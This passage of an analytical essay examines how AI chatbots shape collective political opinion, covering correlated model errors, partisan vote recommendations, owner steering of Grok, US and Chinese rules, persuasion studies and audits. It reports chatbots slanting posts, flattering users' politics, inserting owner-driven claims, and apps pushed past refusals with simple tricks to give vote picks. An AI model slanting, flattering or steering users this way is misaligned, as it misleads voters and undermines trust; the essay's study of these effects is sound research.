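| One assistant that everyone copies | 90% | 90% |
| Three assistants with independent errors, a third of voters each | 90% | 97% |
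| The same three, but half of each one's errors are common to all | 90% | 94% |
| Five independent news outlets, a fifth of voters each | 60% | 68% |
| Their own independent judgement | 45% | 16% |

If the residents are right 60% of the time on their own, copying the assistant makes each of them more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. Independent mistakes mostly cancel out in a vote, but copied mistakes all fall on the same questions. With three assistants, at least two have to be wrong on the same question to mislead the majority. If their errors are independent, this happens on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of questions.

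That protection disappears if more than half the voters use the same assistant, because its answer always wins the vote. The group is then right as often as that assistant is, 90% of the time, however good the other assistants are. Judging by web visits, ChatGPT's share is already above half.

The 98% figure assumes that people's errors are independent, which is rarely true of public opinion. People hear about politics from the same outlets and party leaders, so their errors are correlated even without an assistant. The row with five news outlets is closer to this situation, and there the assistant raises the majority's accuracy from 68% to 90%. On some subjects, most people are wrong in the same direction. For example, people in many countries greatly overestimate how many immigrants live there. Such subjects resemble the 45% case, in which the assistant is an enormous improvement.

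The 98% case fits questions on which people have separate first-hand knowledge. Residents who pass different polling stations on their way to work could together produce a better answer than an assistant that has read one article. Local news, workplaces and specialist fields have a lot of such knowledge, and copying would do the most harm there.

For most questions in national politics, a group that copied one assistant that is right 90% of the time would probably be right more often than it is now. But the group's remaining mistakes would be harder to correct, because nobody in it would have the right answer to those questions. Among 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, about 60 have the right answer to any given question and can argue for it.

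A little independent checking can prevent this. If each resident separately accepts 40% of the assistant's wrong answers and otherwise reaches the right one, the majority will overrule the assistant on about 98% of its mistakes, but on only about 2% if each accepts 60%. Real people's checks are less independent than this, because people often fall for the same wrong answers. Even so, whether most people catch a given mistake matters a great deal to the group.

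### How alike the assistants are

Competing assistants protect people from a shared mistake only if the assistants make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

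Models can also share a slant. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the writer's meaning. They scored how strongly each version supported one side. The models tended to push posts in the same direction, such as towards gun control and against atheism. But their answers favoured atheism when they were asked about it directly, so a test that only asks for a model's opinions can miss how it changes the opinions expressed in other people's posts. Eight of the nine were open-weight models, some of them small, so the leading chatbots may behave differently.

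Assistants differ sharply on other political tasks. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate in each. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

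OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a channel for developers and had demanded a recommendation. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. But Parikh later used simple tricks to get similar recommendations from the apps (Сизов, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, 2026). Much of the difference seems to come from what the models look up. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and posts on X in 41%. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases (Begeek, *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk*, 2026).

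Assistants also vary in reliability. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of questions about voting in the US midterms, rated 89% of GPT-5.5's answers accurate, specific and complete, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. If both models faced the same questions, GPT-5.5 met that standard and Muse Spark did not on at least 28% of them, and a second opinion from the better assistant would have helped there.

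Two users of the same assistant may also get different answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions just before the midterms, with its memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference was in emphasis, since ChatGPT gave an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. The results are preliminary and the shift is small, but the test used real accounts, which most earlier tests of flattery did not.

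Wording can have a larger effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) swapped the terms preferred by one side of an issue for the other side's in otherwise matched questions. In 16.9% of the comparisons, the swap reversed which side an open-weight model supported.

These studies suggest that assistants make many of the same factual mistakes but can differ on politics, depending on their sources, their instructions and the user. This is a worse combination than Matthews hopes for, because a group benefits when its members' factual errors are independent, while partisan disagreement over how to vote helps it little.

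### Steering by owners

The best-documented cases of a company changing a popular chatbot's political answers involve xAI's Grok. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and began publishing those instructions. In July, Grok received the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims that preceded its praise of Hitler. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) recounts how, in the same period, the programmer Simon Willison discovered that Grok was searching for Elon Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. Willison found no instruction to do this, so an owner's opinions may influence a model even when nobody has asked for it.

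Those changes were crude enough for users to notice within days. In 2026, Tsirtsis and colleagues found a subtler change in X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok add context to other people's posts. Using X's published instructions, they asked Grok to explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok wrote three claims about each post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170 claims. A second model sorted the claims by which side they supported.

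For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of the claims backed the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion, most of the claims backed the post and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated tests of the same posts, the researchers estimated that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to back a post if the post opposed abortion than if it supported abortion rights.

They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Removing the instruction for Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" eliminated about 20 of the 24 points, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular opinions.) The test covered only 78 posts on one topic, abortion, but it shows that a single sentence in a chatbot's instructions can tilt its answers on a subject the sentence doesn't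 mention.

### Steering by governments

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion ("DEI").

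In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts, and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Under the order, a company can show compliance by disclosing documents such as its model's instructions and test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights. The order applies only to models the government buys. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust the model it offers to everyone. It is unclear whether any company has done so.

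Chinese regulations in force since August 2023 require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also require companies to make answers more accurate. A 2024 technical standard explains how to test for compliance. Each company keeps one list of questions that its model should refuse and another of questions that it should answer. When tested on a sample from each list, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit prevents companies from refusing everything political, so users get confident official answers on many sensitive subjects and refusals on the rest.

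These rules can affect people outside China. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, received 32.1% of Russian visits to the seven chatbots that Momentic tracks, and the most capable open-weight model is also Chinese.

### What a slant does to opinion

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether a factually accurate summary can change people's political opinions. The researchers, from Yale and Rutgers, had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's account, GPT-4o's ordinary summary, or a GPT-4o summary with a liberal or conservative framing. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely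 conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers averaged 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading GPT-4o's ordinary summary. The liberal framing raised the average to 3.67, and the conservative framing lowered it to 3.36. The liberal framing moved readers of every political outlook, while the conservative framing had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives.

These effects are small, the largest being about a twentieth of the scale, and the researchers measured them immediately after people had read about just two events. Wikipedia has its own framing, so the results don't show that GPT-4o's ordinary summary was less fair. But they do show that an assistant can influence people who only wanted to learn some history, even when no one has told it to persuade them. The effect extends beyond politics. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes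 research in which people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summary was more positive.

A slight slant might grow as people influence each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with a social network in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and what their contacts appear to think. An AI system edits everyone's posts and moves each one part of the way towards its own position. Let λ be the weight people give their original opinion, and let *m* be the share of a writer's opinion that survives the edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and contacts influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by

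(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*))

times the shift that a single round of editing would cause.

For example, suppose the average opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.4, the AI's position is 0.8, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way toward the AI's position. One round of editing raises the average expressed opinion by 0.04. If people give their original opinions a weight of 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 1.9, and the average eventually rises by nearly 0.08. In simulations on part of Twitter's real network, with 60% of users adopting the AI editor, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one.

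The multiplier depends on assumptions that may not hold. Real users might notice that posts had started to sound alike and discount them. LinkedIn has also since withdrawn the editing tool that inspired the example. Studies of political campaigns mostly find small effects, which is another reason for caution. A safer conclusion is that slants in the same direction add up, while opposing slants from many sources partly cancel out.

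### Choice among providers

Competition already gives people a remedy. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by about 20 percentage points in twenty months, so users evidently switch. If one company slanted its answers badly enough for people to notice, they could leave within minutes.

Noticing a chatbot's bias matters because a reputation for bias limits its influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT discussed an economic question with people whose views contradicted most economists', and it persuaded them less if they had first read a warning that it was biased against their party. Unfortunately, ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' view, so the warnings protected people's misconceptions. A politician could use such warnings to weaken an honest assistant's influence.

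When several assistants are available, people can also pick the one that agrees with them. Republicans already ask Grok more often than Democrats do, and people tend to prefer a chatbot that flatters them. If supporters of each party settled on their own assistant, chatbots would diverge, much as cable news channels did after the era of three television networks. So far, most Americans of both parties seem to use the same few products, and memory tilts ChatGPT's answers only mildly, far too little to give each party its own version of the facts.

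People also have less choice than it appears, because different brands can use the same model. Musk said in October that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for some work, according to *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026). Someone who checks one brand's answer against another's may therefore be getting both answers from the same model.

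### Open weights and published rules

Open-weight models limit what any provider can do. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it after the company changes its policies, and nobody can secretly rewrite its instructions. Others can also retrain it. In early 2025 Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors suppress. Retraining can add a slant just as easily.

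A lag of three to six months matters little here, since last spring's best model can explain voter ID rules well. But few people will install their own model, so most would still rely on whichever company ran one for them. Weights also reveal little about why a model answers as it does. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

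Published instructions can help outsiders explain a model's answers. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's tilt on abortion to one sentence only because X had published it. But a company can publish some of its instructions and not others. According to Begeek, the Convovo researchers found extra instructions in some of Grok's queries that they had not written and could not normally see. Outsiders can also read the honesty rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, but they can't see how training applied them.

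### Outside audits and source links

Whatever the rules require, auditors can test the answers directly. Such tests have already produced useful comparisons, such as ISD's range of 61% to 89% on voting questions, and they can be very large. In 2024, MIT researchers collected 16 million election-related answers and concluded that chatbots were "sensitive to steering" (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*).

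An audit describes a product that may have changed by the time the audit is read. During the research for States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned only lists of links. Companies also object, often fairly, that auditors have tested the developer channel and not the app. The Algorithms+Elections Project avoided both problems by having real people use their own accounts in the last four days before the election. This is the best model for future audits, though it is slow and expensive.

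Auditors have little legal backing. The European Union requires very large online platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate and to give approved researchers access to data. But Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that EU law probably doesn't forbid a platform's AI from nudging people's posts or explanations towards one side. A company could therefore fail an audit for such nudging and face only bad publicity.

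Links to sources help auditors more than readers, who seldom click on them. The Convovo researchers used links to learn that Grok was drawing on partisan voter guides. Links could also expose correlated errors, if three assistants that all give the answer "ten stations" cite the same article. They are much less useful against framing, since every fact in GPT-4o's summaries of the Seattle strike was accurate.

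### Official standards and public-interest models

A government could go further and require truthfulness by law. Evans and colleagues worried that someone would capture such a standard, and existing rules suggest the worry is reasonable. The American order calls for accuracy, neutrality and honesty about uncertainty, which are close to what advocates of truthful AI want, but its example of dogma is one side's ideas. A later administration could keep the language about truth and change the example. In China, the same regulations require both accuracy and socialist values, and the ruling party decides what happens when they conflict. The safest official standards would cover narrow matters with a public record, such as voting dates and drug doses, and leave disputed questions to competing evaluators.

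Governments and charities can also fund their own models. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, so outsiders can examine every stage. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with too few speakers to interest most companies. Public funding carries a risk of political control, as it does for public broadcasters. Releasing the weights, data and code makes interference easier to detect but doesn't prevent it.

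A public model is also likely to be weaker than the commercial leaders, and so less popular, but it could still be useful for checking their answers. Suppose that a commercial assistant is right on 90 yes-or-no questions out of 100, and a public model with independent errors is right on 80. They would disagree on about 26 questions, and someone who looked up only those would catch eight of the assistant's ten mistakes with about a quarter of the work of checking everything. On the 74 questions where they agreed, the answer would be right 97% of the time. These figures depend on the errors being independent, so a public model that learned from the same text as its rivals, or from their answers, would be a much poorer check on them. Its funders therefore have a reason to spend money on sources that commercial models lack, such as local archives and council records, as well as on computing power.
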